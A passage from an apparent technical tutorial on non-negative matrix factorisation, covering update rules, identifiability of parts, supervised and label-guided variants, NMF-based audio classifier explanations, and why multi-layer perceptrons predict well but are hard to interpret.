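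Suppose the basis vectors are (1,0) and (1,1), the input is the toy query (0.9, 0.2), and the code starts at (1,1). The reconstruction is then (2,1), with a squared error of 1.85. The basis vectors' overlaps are 0.9 and 1.1 with the input, and 2 and 3 with the reconstruction. The update multiplies each code entry by the ratio of its two overlaps, which changes the code to (0.45, 0.37). The new reconstruction is (0.82, 0.37), with an error of 0.035. The exact code is (0.7, 0.2), but the updates approach it slowly, and the second one only lowers the error to 0.024.

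The projected-gradient update takes an ordinary gradient step and then replaces any negative entry with zero:

$$h \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ h - \eta\, W^\top (W h - x)\bigr)$$

From the same starting point, a step size $\eta$ of 0.3 gives the code (0.67, 0.43) and an error of 0.09. With $\eta = 1$, both entries become negative, so the code is set to (0, 0). The next step moves it to (0.9, 1.1), where the error is 2.02, higher than at the start. A safe step size is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, or 0.38 here.

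Lee and Seung show that their update is a gradient step in which each entry has its own step size, $h_a / (W^\top W h)_a$. These steps can be large, yet the error never increases. Lee and Seung prove this by constructing a simpler function that equals the error at the current code and is at least as high everywhere else. The update moves to the lowest point of that function, where the true error cannot be higher than before.

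They conclude that the procedure finds a local optimum. This is slightly too strong, because multiplication cannot change an entry that is exactly zero. If the code in the example starts at (1, 0), it moves to (0.9, 0) and stays there, although raising the second entry would reduce the error. The multiplicative update therefore needs to start with every entry above zero, while the projected-gradient update can raise an entry from zero.

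To encode a new input, one keeps $W$ fixed and repeats only the update for its code. Vogel calls this the inference step and calls the update of $W$ the learning step.

### Choices that shape the parts

The builder has to choose the rank, the number of basis vectors. They can't choose it by minimising training error, because the best achievable error never rises as the rank increases. A rank that is too low merges things that vary separately, and one that is too high splits them into fragments. It makes sense to try several ranks and compare how well each predicts entries of $V$ left out of the fit, or how accurate a classifier using the codes is on validation data.

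Squared error treats a miss of one unit the same whether the true value is 1 or 100. The usual alternative, which Fu and colleagues suggest for counts, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(x \,\Vert\, \hat{x}) = \sum_i \left( x_i \log \frac{x_i}{\hat{x}_i} - x_i + \hat{x}_i \right)$$

The KL divergence is 0.31 when the true count is 1 and the reconstruction is 2, but only 0.005 when the true count is 100 and the reconstruction is 101. KL therefore suits word counts, where rare words can matter as much as common ones. It has its own multiplicative updates, which use the ratio of each value to its reconstruction.

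Scaling the features needs more care than it does for nearest neighbours, because subtracting the average would produce negative values. Each feature can only be divided by a positive constant, such as its standard deviation. The columns of $W$ also need a fixed length or sum, because doubling a basis vector and halving its entries in the codes leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Without this constraint, a code entry of 5 does not necessarily mean a larger contribution than an entry of 0.5.

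To make each input use few parts, a builder can add a penalty on the sum of the code entries. This also requires fixing the scale of the basis vectors. Otherwise the fit can lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and enlarging the basis vectors to match, without making the codes any sparser.

Fitting usually starts from random positive numbers, and different starts can lead to different answers. It is common to run several fits and keep the one with the lowest error, but the other runs can be used to check whether the parts are stable.

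### Why addition favours parts

When a model can subtract, a reader may learn little about an input from the basis vectors it uses. Suppose the basis vectors are (1,1) and (1,−1). The image (1,0) is half of the first plus half of the second, because their second pixels cancel. A reader who looked at the first basis vector would think the image had two lit pixels.

Because all the numbers are non-negative, no basis vector can cancel the brightness that another adds. An accurate reconstruction can therefore use a basis vector only for images in which all of the vector's lit pixels are also lit. A vector that shows only a mouth fits many more faces than one that shows a whole face, so a small basis reconstructs faces more accurately when its vectors show reusable parts.

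Lee and Seung tested this in 1999 on 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels. They learned 49 basis images with each of three methods. Vector quantisation, which represents each face by one prototype, learned whole faces. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and allows negative numbers, learned "eigenfaces", some of which looked like distorted faces. NMF learned localised features, including several versions of mouths and noses in different positions. Its basis images and codes both contained many zeros. Fu and colleagues repeated the NMF experiment with 13,232 larger photographs and also obtained recognisable pieces of faces.

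In the same paper, Lee and Seung applied NMF to word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles, with 200 basis vectors. The word "lead" had a high weight in two of these vectors, once alongside "metal" and "copper" and once alongside "person" and "rules". NMF represented the entry on the US constitution by combining a basis vector about courts with one about presidents and Congress.

The faces were an easy case because they all looked straight ahead and the researchers had aligned them by hand. Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity was enough to find parts in general. They expected objects photographed from very different angles, or with many moving joints, to need a model with several layers.

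### One dataset, several sets of parts

Even a perfect fit may not determine the parts. Take two inputs, (2,1) and (1,2), as the columns of $V$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the first factorisation, the basis is the identity matrix, and each input is a mixture of two single-feature parts. In the second, the basis is the data, and each input is itself a part. Both factorisations have zero error, as does one with a basis in between, such as (3,1) and (1,3).

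*Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (Qi, van der Heijden and Prins, 2025) shows the same freedom in a table of men and women by self-assessed health. Men make up 54.8% of the people in very good health and 37.9% of those in very bad health. One exact basis is "all men" and "all women", which makes the group in "regular" health a mixture of 42.5% "all men" and 57.5% "all women". Another exact basis is the very good row and the very bad row, which makes the same group a mixture of roughly 27% very good and 73% very bad. A reader would interpret these two sets of parts quite differently.

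Prediction accuracy can't be used to tell which interpretation is right. If two bases with the same number of linearly independent columns reconstruct the same inputs exactly, a linear transformation turns one set of codes into the other. Any linear readout from one set therefore has an equivalent for the other that makes identical predictions.

### When the parts can be trusted

The non-negative combinations of two basis vectors fill a wedge. For an exact factorisation, the wedge must contain all the data and stay within the region where both features are non-negative. The inputs (2,1) and (1,2) lie inside that region, so the edges of the wedge can move, and different pairs of basis vectors fit the data exactly. The toy images (1,0) and (0,1) lie on the region's boundary, so the edges must pass through them. Their exact two-part factorisation is therefore unique, apart from the order and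 scale of the parts.

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, turned this argument into conditions for image collections in 2003. They consider objects with several moving parts, such as limbs, each of which can take several positions. NMF recovers every limb position, up to order and scale, if:

- each image really is a non-negative sum of limbs in particular positions
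- each limb position has at least one pixel that no other limb position lights
- the collection contains every combination of positions.

Swimmer is a test set of 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso, which never moves, appeared in several of the parts. This is expected because every image contains the left arm in exactly one position, so attaching the torso to all four left-arm positions reconstructs every image perfectly. Attaching it to another limb works just as well. When two things always occur together, reconstruction error doesn't favour separating them, so a part may be a whole object.

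Later work has looked for conditions that apply more widely. The strictest is separability, which for the codes means that each part appears alone in at least one input. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) says remote-sensing researchers call this the pure-pixel assumption, because it requires each material to have a pixel that shows only that material. If each part also has a feature to itself, the factorisation is unique, but *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most datasets do not satisfy both requirements.

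*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows how to check both requirements from the data alone. For an exact factorisation with $R$ parts, the data pass the test if $R$ inputs and $R$ features can be chosen and paired so that each chosen feature is non-zero in its own input and zero in the other chosen inputs. The toy images pass, but (2,1) and (1,2) fail because they contain no zeros. The test applies to exact factorisations, so it is less useful for noisy measurements, where true zeros may be rare.

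A weaker requirement is that the codes are "sufficiently scattered". They need not include pure examples, but must spread far enough to reach every face of the non-negative region, so each part must be absent from some inputs. The main theorem, given in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), is that the exact factorisation is unique if the codes and the basis are both sufficiently scattered and the rank of $V$ equals the number of parts. According to Fu and colleagues, randomly generated codes are almost always sufficiently scattered when each part is absent from at least $R-1$ inputs.

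The basis is the more likely obstacle. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that codes are typically sparse enough but the basis often is not, for instance in imaging. Fu and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with known factors. With 15 parts and zeros in both factors, the mean squared error of the recovered codes was 0.0014. When the basis had no zeros, the error was 0.13, even though the data came from a non-negative factorisation.

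One remedy is to choose, among the factorisations that fit, the one whose basis vectors enclose the smallest volume. In the same simulation, this reduced the error for the dense basis from 0.13 to 0.0006. The method requires only that the codes be sufficiently scattered and sum to 1, and rescaling the inputs can often make them sum to 1. For the inputs (2,1) and (1,2), it would choose the inputs themselves as the basis, which is correct only if they are pure examples, as the method has to assume.

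### Refitting and matching the columns

These conditions are hard to verify on real data, but one can check which parts recur by refitting the model. A reasonable procedure is to run NMF from ten or more random starts, scale every column of $W$ to length 1, and find the one-to-one matching of columns between each pair of runs that has the highest total cosine similarity (for two columns of length 1, the cosine similarity is their dot product). A part that has a close match in every run is a better candidate for a name than one that appears only once.

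When two runs find different parts, their final errors help to explain why. If the errors clearly differ, the run with the higher error has probably stopped at a poor solution. If they are nearly equal, the data may support both sets of parts, and more computation will not help to choose between them.

Similarity scores can be misleadingly high, because non-negative vectors never point in opposite directions. The basis vectors (1,0) and (2,1) from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.89, even though they belong to different interpretations of the data. One should therefore compare the similarity of columns matched across runs with the similarity between different columns of the same run. Agreement across runs also doesn't prove that the parts are real, since the algorithm may reach the same one of several equally good answers from every start. For example, every run on Swimmer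 could wrongly attach the torso to the same arm.

### Predicting labels from the codes

The simplest way to predict labels with NMF is to fit it to the inputs, then train a classifier on the codes. Because NMF is fitted without the labels, it may discard the information needed to predict them. Suppose an image has two pixels that vary between 0 and 1, and a third that is either 0 or 0.1 and determines the class. Ignoring the third pixel adds at most 0.01 to the squared error of an image, while ignoring either of the others can add up to 1. With two basis vectors, NMF will therefore use them for the first two pixels. The code will then contain almost no information about the class, so a more powerful classifier would help little.

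Real images can have the same problem. In the example from Barceló and colleagues, only a few pixels separated the 4 from a 9, and a reconstruction that blurred them would still have a low total error. A higher rank keeps more detail but leaves more parts to read. Another solution is to fit the factorisation with labels.

The other weakness is that parts combine only by addition. If the non-negativity constraint holds no code entry at zero, the code is a linear function of the input, so a linear readout from it cannot do better than a linear classifier on the original features. In the toy problem, the exact two-part code is the two pixel values, which is why a readout without a bias term could not classify all three images. Vogel notes a related limitation. Doubling an image's brightness doubles its code and all of its scores, so the ranking of the classes stays the same.

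These two failures are easier to repair because the code still contains the information. In the toy problem, adding a bias term is enough, since the classifier can then predict "both lit" when the code entries sum to more than 1.5. A nonlinear classifier such as k-NN or an MLP would also work, although an MLP would make the step from parts to label hard to read.

A larger basis with a sparsity penalty can solve the toy problem even without a bias. If we add (1,1), scaled to length 1, as a third basis vector, the image (1,1) can be coded exactly by either the two single-pixel parts, with entries adding up to 2, or the new part alone, with an entry of 1.41. A small penalty favours the second code, and the readout can assign "both lit" to the new part. But the basis now has one column per training image, so the model is much like nearest neighbours.

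It is hard to give a typical accuracy for this two-stage method because, as Vogel observes, research on NMF mainly concerns unsupervised tasks, which have no classification accuracy to report. Nouri, Rotermund and colleagues (2025) say in *Including local feature interactions in deep non-negative matrix factorization networks improves performance* that NMF on its own typically cannot match convolutional networks. They also report 81.5% on CIFAR-10 for a network made of NMF layers, but they used the labels to train the basis vectors, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary NMF. Someone considering the method can measure the loss in accuracy by training the same classifier on the codes and on the original features. If accuracy on held-out data is much lower with the codes, the factorisation has probably discarded something useful.

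### Semi-NMF

NMF cannot represent negative values, which rules out standardised measurements and many neural network activations. Semi-NMF allows negative values in $V$ and $W$ and requires only the codes to be non-negative. Fitting still alternates between the two factors, but the update for $W$ becomes an ordinary least-squares problem. The projected-gradient update for the codes is unchanged. The multiplicative updates given above no longer apply, because their ratios can be negative.

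In semi-NMF, each code entry is still the non-negative amount of a basis vector in the input. But one basis vector can cancel part of another, so something visible in an active basis vector may be absent from the input. Vogel therefore treats semi-NMF as an option that may reduce interpretability.

It also makes the parts less certain. The toy images have only one exact two-part NMF, but semi-NMF also allows the basis vectors (2,−1) and (−1,2), from which (1,0) is two-thirds of the first plus one-third of the second. Donoho and Stodden explain that, without a non-negativity constraint on the basis vectors, one can always widen the region they enclose. There are therefore infinitely many exact solutions.

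An extra criterion can restore uniqueness. Fu and colleagues describe one that minimises the volume of the basis while fixing the sum of each part's code entries across all inputs. In their simulation, it recovered sufficiently scattered codes almost exactly, even when the basis contained many negative values. Fitting 15 parts this way took about 14 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for ordinary NMF.

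## Adding labels to a matrix factorisation

NMF fitted to the inputs alone can discard a faint detail that determines the class. Including the labels in the fit can prevent this. The simplest way is to add the labels to the data matrix as a few extra rows. At the other extreme, some methods change the parts only in ways that improve the prediction.

### Factorising inputs and labels together

Let $Y$ be a matrix with one training label vector per column. Semi-supervised NMF gives the inputs and the labels their own basis matrices but a shared code:

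$$\min_{W_x,\,W_y,\,H\ \ge\ 0}\ \lVert V - W_xH\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Y - W_yH\rVert^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much a label error counts relative to a reconstruction error. *On a Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes this as the most popular version of the method. It needs no new algorithm because the two factorisations stack into one, as *Semi-supervised NMF Models for Topic Modeling in Learning Tasks* (2020) points out. One can multiply the labels $Y$ by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, put them on top of $V$, and run ordinary NMF on the taller matrix.

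In the earlier three-pixel example, ignoring the decisive pixel added at most 0.01 to an image's squared error. With two equally common classes, a code that contains no information about the class now adds at least $0.5\lambda$ per image to the loss on average, because the best guess for the label is (0.5, 0.5), so even a modest $\lambda$ makes the class worth encoding.

If some examples have no label, a second matrix of ones and zeros, called a mask, removes the missing labels from the sum. Those examples then influence only the input parts. *Semi-supervised Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Document Classification* (2022) uses masks for both missing labels and missing input values, and reports that earlier work improved clustering and classification by adding labels.

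To label a new input, one keeps $W_x$ fixed, infers $h$ from the input alone and computes $W_y h$. *Analysis of Legal Documents via Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2021) distinguishes this from a semi-supervised procedure in which the matrix includes the test documents during training, with their labels masked. Training then fits the parts to the test documents too, which may help, but labelling cases as they arrive would require refitting the model each time.

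### The codes change when the label is missing

The label helps determine the code during training but is unavailable at test time, so the readout $W_y$ may receive codes unlike the ones it was fitted to.

In the toy problem, this can make the model misclassify a training image whose label it had fitted with no error. Suppose the joint fit learns the three training examples as its basis vectors, so $W_x$ has the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and $W_y$ holds their labels. Both terms of the objective are then zero. With its label attached, the image (1,1) has only one exact code, (0,0,1). Without the label, (1,1,0) reconstructs the image just as well, as does any mixture of the two codes. If the code starts at (1,1,1), the multiplicative update moves it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in one step and leaves it there, because the reconstruction is already perfect. The scores are then 1 for "one lit" and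 0.5 for "both lit", so the model picks the wrong label.

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this problem and may hide it. A larger $\lambda$ penalises label errors more heavily, so the training codes adapt more to the labels and the training accuracy looks better. Anyone who fits such a model should recompute every code without labels before measuring accuracy, including on the training set.

Refitting the readout to the recomputed codes is a partial remedy. In the toy problem, those codes are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Non-negative least squares then gives the image (1,1) a score of 0.67 for "one lit" and 1 for "both lit", so the model classifies all three images correctly. This works because the label-free codes still separate the classes. If they did not, the parts would have to change.

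### Pulling the codes of a class together

Instead of reconstructing the labels, one can use them to arrange the codes. A discriminant penalty, borrowed from Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, rewards codes that lie close to the average of their own class and class averages that lie far apart:

$$\lVert V - W_xH\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i \lVert h_i - m_{c(i)}\rVert^2 - \beta \sum_c n_c \lVert m_c - m\rVert^2$$

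Here $m_{c(i)}$ is the average code of example $i$'s class, $m$ is the average of all codes, and $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$. As with a sparsity penalty, the columns of $W_x$ need a fixed length.

The penalty worsens reconstruction when a class contains dissimilar inputs. Constrained concept factorisation, which *Dual-constrained Deep Semi-Supervised Coupled Factorization Network with Enriched Prior* (2020) describes, is the clearest example because it forces all labelled examples of a class to have exactly the same code. In the toy problem, (1,0) and (0,1) would then share a code and therefore a reconstruction. The best shared reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), the grey image that LVQ produced with one prototype for the class. A strong discriminant penalty similarly pushes NMF away from reusable parts and towards one typical image per class.

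At test time, the class is unknown, so the penalty cannot be applied. The model computes the code from the input alone and passes it to a classifier, such as one that picks the class with the nearest average code. Without the penalty to hold them together, test codes will usually be more spread out than training codes, and classes that looked well separated in training may overlap.

*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Semi-supervised Dimensionality Reduction* (2011) uses the labels less directly. It first trains a linear classifier on the labelled inputs and represents it by two non-negative vectors, each a weighted sum of training inputs. The factorisation then reconstructs both the data and these two vectors, with a parameter $\lambda$ to balance the two aims. Discarding features that the classifier needed therefore increases the loss. But the classifier stays fixed during the factorisation,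 so the parts can't improve it.

### Learning the parts from the prediction loss

The mismatch disappears if training also computes every code from the input alone. The labels can then affect the codes only by changing the parts. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) shows how to do this for sparse coding, a relative of NMF that allows negative numbers and keeps most code entries at zero. Its basis matrix is usually called a dictionary.

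The problem has two levels. The inner level computes the code for one input, with the dictionary fixed:

$$h^*(x, W_x) = \arg\min_h\ \tfrac12\lVert x - W_xh\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\lVert h\rVert_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

The term with $\lambda_1$ is a sparsity penalty. The outer level chooses the dictionary and the readout to minimise the average prediction loss, with a small penalty on large readout weights:

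$$\min_{W_x,\,W_y}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(y,\ W_y\,h^*(x, W_x)\bigr)\bigr] + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\lVert W_y\rVert^2$$

The label $y$ appears only at the outer level, so a new input gets its code in the same way as a training input.

Improving the dictionary by gradient descent requires knowing how the solution of the inner problem changes with the dictionary, but that solution has corners, where its slope is undefined. For example, with a single basis vector (1,0), $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, an image whose first pixel is $x_1$ has code $x_1 - 0.1$ if $x_1$ is above 0.1 and zero otherwise. The slope of the code as a function of $x_1$ is defined everywhere except at $x_1 = 0.1$, above which the code becomes nonzero.

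The same holds with many basis vectors. As long as the set $\Lambda$ of non-zero entries and their signs $s_\Lambda$ stay the same, the code has a smooth formula:

$$h^*_\Lambda = (W_\Lambda^\top W_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}(W_\Lambda^\top x - \lambda_1 s_\Lambda)$$

Here $W_\Lambda$ contains the columns of $W_x$ in use. The slope is undefined only where an entry enters or leaves the set. If the inputs follow a continuous distribution, these points have probability zero and don't affect the average loss. Mairal and colleagues prove that this average is differentiable when $\lambda_2$ is positive. A positive $\lambda_2$ guarantees that each input has exactly one code, which changes continuously with the input and the dictionary.

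The gradient for one example follows from the formula. Let $\beta$ be zero outside $\Lambda$, and on $\Lambda$ let it be $(W_\Lambda^\top W_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}$ times the slope of the loss with respect to the code. Then

$$\nabla_{W_x}\ell = -W_x\beta\, h^{*\top} + (x - W_xh^*)\,\beta^\top$$

For an image with one pixel of brightness 1, a basis vector of 1 and the same penalties as before, the code is 0.9. Suppose the target is also 1, the readout multiplies the code by 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Then $\beta$ is −0.1 and the gradient is 0.08, so gradient descent shrinks the basis vector. Reducing it to 0.99 raises the code to 0.908, which is closer to the target. But the reconstruction, which is the code times the basis vector, worsens from 0.900 to 0.899. The outer loss doesn't penalise this because it has no reconstruction term.

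The procedure starts from a dictionary learned without labels, because the problem is not convex and a poor start can lead to poor results. It then repeatedly draws a batch of examples, solves the inner problem for each one, takes a gradient step on both matrices and shortens any column of $W_x$ longer than 1. Mairal and colleagues note that the theory does not guarantee convergence for this kind of gradient descent, although the method worked well in their experiments. In most of these experiments they set $\lambda_2$ to zero, which their proof does not cover. In one case, the recovery of image patches from a few measurements, training did not converge until they made $\lambda_2$ positive.

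On MNIST, with 300 basis vectors per dictionary, Mairal and colleagues reduced the test error from 2.36% to 0.54% by learning the dictionaries with the prediction loss instead of without labels. With labels and 50 basis vectors, the error was 0.96%, still lower than with 300 and no labels. The gain was much smaller on a harder problem, telling small patches of genuine Bruegel paintings from patches of imitations. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.0%, and both figures had a spread of about two points.

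The digit result is less encouraging for readability. Mairal and colleagues trained a separate dictionary of 300 basis vectors for each digit, so the most accurate model has 3,000. Each image used only about 15 of the 300 in a dictionary, which helps, but the basis vectors can contain negative values, and nothing in the training encouraged them to resemble strokes. The method can address both problems. They mention that non-negativity constraints would turn it into a supervised NMF, and they give a version that mixes the prediction loss with the reconstruction loss. They used that version to learn from unlabelled digits, and reached an error of 5.81% with only 300 labelled ones.

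### Fixed parts with codes from a neural network

One can also learn the parts first, freeze them and train a neural network to produce the codes. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) does this to explain sound classifiers that are already trained. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a classifier that is interpretable by design.

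Both systems represent a recording as a spectrogram $X$, a matrix of loudness values with one row per frequency and one column per moment. NMF with a sparsity penalty learns a dictionary $W$ of spectral patterns from the training recordings. Each row of a second matrix, $H$, gives the loudness of one pattern at each moment. A network computes $H$ from the outputs of the last three blocks of a convolutional classifier, replacing the optimisation that NMF would normally use to find it. A second component takes a weighted average of each row of $H$ over time, and a linear layer turns these averages into class scores.

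In the 2022 version, the classifier is already trained and stays fixed. The new components minimise

$$L_{\text{fid}} + \alpha\,\lVert X - WH\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert H\rVert_1$$

where the fidelity loss $L_{\text{fid}}$ measures disagreement with the classifier's output. The other terms ask for codes that rebuild the spectrogram and use few patterns. To explain a prediction, the system multiplies each pattern's average activation by its weight for the predicted class. It keeps the patterns with the largest products and converts their share of the spectrogram back into sound, so a person can listen to the explanation.

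Parekh and colleagues tested this on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes such as animal noises and household sounds. The explanation model's top class matched the classifier's for only 65.7% of clips, which illustrates Rudin's objection to imitations. The selected patterns did affect the classifier's output, though. With the most inclusive selection, removing them from the recording lowered the probability of the predicted class by a median of 0.113, while removing the same number of other patterns at random had almost no effect. With the strictest selection, the median drop was 0.002.

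Parekh and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate how well each explanation matched the relevant part of a street recording. Listeners preferred the NMF explanations to those of SLIME, an earlier method, for music, dogs and alert signals. They preferred SLIME for machinery impacts and had no clear preference for the other classes.

The 2023 version makes its final predictions from the averaged codes, so it no longer has to match a separate classifier to be faithful. It trains all the network's layers together, keeps the pattern dictionary fixed, and adds an ordinary classification loss on the convolutional network's own output. The table compares it with other systems on ESC-50, SONYC-UST (noise recordings from sensors in New York) and OpenMIC-2018 (20,000 ten-second music clips labelled by instrument). Recordings in the last two datasets can have several labels, so the table reports the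 area under the precision-recall curve and a weighted F1 score for them. Both scores balance missed labels against false ones and have a maximum of 1.

| System | ESC-50 | SONYC-UST | OpenMIC-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network alone | 82.5% | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| Network with fixed NMF dictionary | 70.1% | 0.581 | 0.825 |
| APNet, a prototype network | 63.6% | 0.422 | 0.563 |
| NMF dictionary trained with labels | 46.7% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
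| NMF dictionary trained without labels | 39.4% | 0.373 | 0.659 |

Passing the prediction through the NMF codes lowered accuracy by 12 points on ESC-50 but by very little on the other two datasets. Training the dictionary with labels, as Mairal and colleagues did, gave a consistent but modest gain over ordinary NMF, while the network's codes gave a much larger gain.

That gain probably means that some of the network's activations carry information about the class as well as the amount of each pattern in the recording. The two NMF baselines infer their codes from the spectrogram alone, whereas the network computes its codes from layers already trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. The reconstruction loss limits this effect because it penalises codes that describe the sound badly, but small deviations could still help the linear layer. A reader can see exactly how much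 each activation contributed to the score, and can compare $WH$ with the spectrogram, but can't easily find out why the network produced that activation.

### Positive Factor Networks

The coupled factorisation in Vogel's PFC block dates from fifteen years earlier. Vogel (2008), in *Positive factor networks*, linked several NMF models into a network by making them share variables. He intended it mainly for sequences, with audio as the main application. Its basic module for sequences stacks two successive states and factorises them with one code:

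$$\begin{bmatrix} x_t \\ x_{t+1}\end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ W_2\end{bmatrix} h_t$$

Each column of the weights can be read as a rule. One of Vogel's examples has four possible states, with one column leading from state 1 to state 2 and another from state 4 to state 1. If state 1 is active with strength $a$ and state 4 with strength $b$, then $x_t$ is $(a,0,0,b)$ and the predicted next state is $(b,a,0,0)$. The model follows both sequences at once without a special rule for mixtures, which is useful for recordings of several instruments playing together.

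The next state serves as the label here, so the mismatch of joint factorisation recurs. Vogel's example has one rule from state 2 to state 3 and another from state 2 to state 4. Only one code fits when both halves of the column are visible, but when the next state is hidden, both rules fit the visible half equally well, as does any mixture of them.

Learning alternates between an upward and a downward pass. The upward pass applies ordinary NMF updates to the codes and weights of each module. The downward pass recomputes the lower variables from the higher ones, and where modules share a variable, the algorithm replaces their separate values with the average. Vogel observed good convergence on his test data but did not prove that the procedure reaches even a local minimum.

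Each weight update reduces the error of its own module. The procedure does not compute how a change to $W_1$ would affect a prediction made from $x_t$ alone, which the two-level gradient does. Vogel (2023) writes that the earlier models were not competitive on supervised tasks and attributes this to the lack of backpropagation. The PFC block keeps the coupled factorisation but unrolls the inference of the code so that the gradient of the prediction loss can reach the input parts.

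## Why multi-layer perceptrons predict well and are hard to read

Backpropagation, which Positive Factor Networks lacked, suits MLPs well because an MLP computes its code with a fixed formula instead of searching for it. Training can therefore adjust every weight to improve the predictions. The weights are hard to read because training does not require them to resemble anything in the data.

### From input to prediction

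An MLP with one hidden layer computes

$$h = \sigma(W_x^\top x + b), \qquad \hat{y} = W_y h + c$$

Each column of $W_x$ belongs to one hidden unit. The activation function $\sigma$ is often relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The constants in $b$ and $c$ are the biases.

One hidden unit is enough for the toy problem:

$$h = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The value $h$ is 0 for the images (1,0) and (0,1) and 1 for (1,1), so it detects whether both pixels are lit. The readout can use $h$ as the score for "both lit" and $1-h$ as the score for "one lit". For the query (0.9, 0.2), these scores are 0.1 and 0.9.

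A linear classifier with a bias could have done the same. That changes if we add the unlit image (0,0) and ask which images have exactly one lit pixel. For any linear score, the scores of (1,0) and (0,1) have the same total as those of (0,0) and (1,1). The first two therefore can't both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it. An MLP needs only two hidden units:

$$s = \text{relu}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

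This score is 1 for the images with one lit pixel and 0 for the other two. The first unit raises the score as the total brightness increases, and the second lowers it once the total exceeds 1.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Vogel attributes the accuracy of neural networks largely to their ability to minimise whatever loss suits the task. Minimising the loss shapes the hidden units as well as the readout. Backpropagation changes the weight between a pixel and an active hidden unit in proportion to the pixel's brightness and to how much the unit affects the loss. Across examples, these changes add up if the pixel determines the class and tend to cancel out if it is unrelated to the class. The faint third pixel that two-part NMF discarded can thus get a large weight in an MLP, although training may be slow unless one first rescales the pixel.

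An MLP can also subtract. The score $s$ above depends on the second unit counting as evidence against "exactly one lit", which a non-negative readout could not express.

Stacking layers lets a network reuse what it has already computed. For a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, two relu units can compute

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{relu}(x) - 4\,\text{relu}(x-0.5)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Passing the result through the same layer again produces two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten layers have 20 units in total and produce a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A single hidden layer with 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces, because each unit adds only one bend.

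People often explain the power of MLPs with the universal approximation theorem, a version of which Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. According to the theorem, one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. For example, a network with one input can stay within 0.0025 of the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1 by using ten straight pieces of equal width, and each extra bend takes one more unit.

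The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It does not specify how many units a problem needs, and this can grow enormously with the number of features. It also does not guarantee that training will find the weights, or that a network that fits its training examples will predict well on new ones. It can't explain why MLPs outperform more readable models, since some of those models have the same guarantee. Alba and López-Rubio (2026) point out in *From Latent Space to Training Data* that the theorem also covers networks whose hidden units respond only near a centre, much like prototypes.

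### Why the weights are hard to read

Different weights can compute the same function. The simplest case is harmless. Doubling a relu unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing, so the size of a weight means little by itself. But two networks can also make identical predictions with units that mean different things. For any image with non-negative pixels,

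$$\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-1) = \text{relu}(x_1+x_2) + \text{relu}(1-x_1-x_2) - 1$$

The left side is the "both lit" detector. On the right, one unit measures total brightness and the other responds only to dark images. Neither unit detects "both lit", and the prediction loss does not favour either version.

Units can also cancel each other out, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. For the image (1,1), the first unit adds 2 to the score $s$ and the second subtracts 2. A reader who inspected only the first unit would see strong evidence for "exactly one lit", although the final score is zero. With hundreds of units, a prediction may depend on a small difference between large opposing totals.

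A network can also represent more features than it has units. Suppose a layer stores three features in two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies relu. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1, while the other two come to −0.5, which relu turns into zero. If two features occur together, each has a reading of 0.5, and if all three do, they cancel out. This works well for features that seldom occur together, but neither number has a meaning of its own, because the first, for example, rises with one feature and falls with the other two.

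Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition in large networks is still a hypothesis. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* as the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger, sparser one whose computations are not tangled together.

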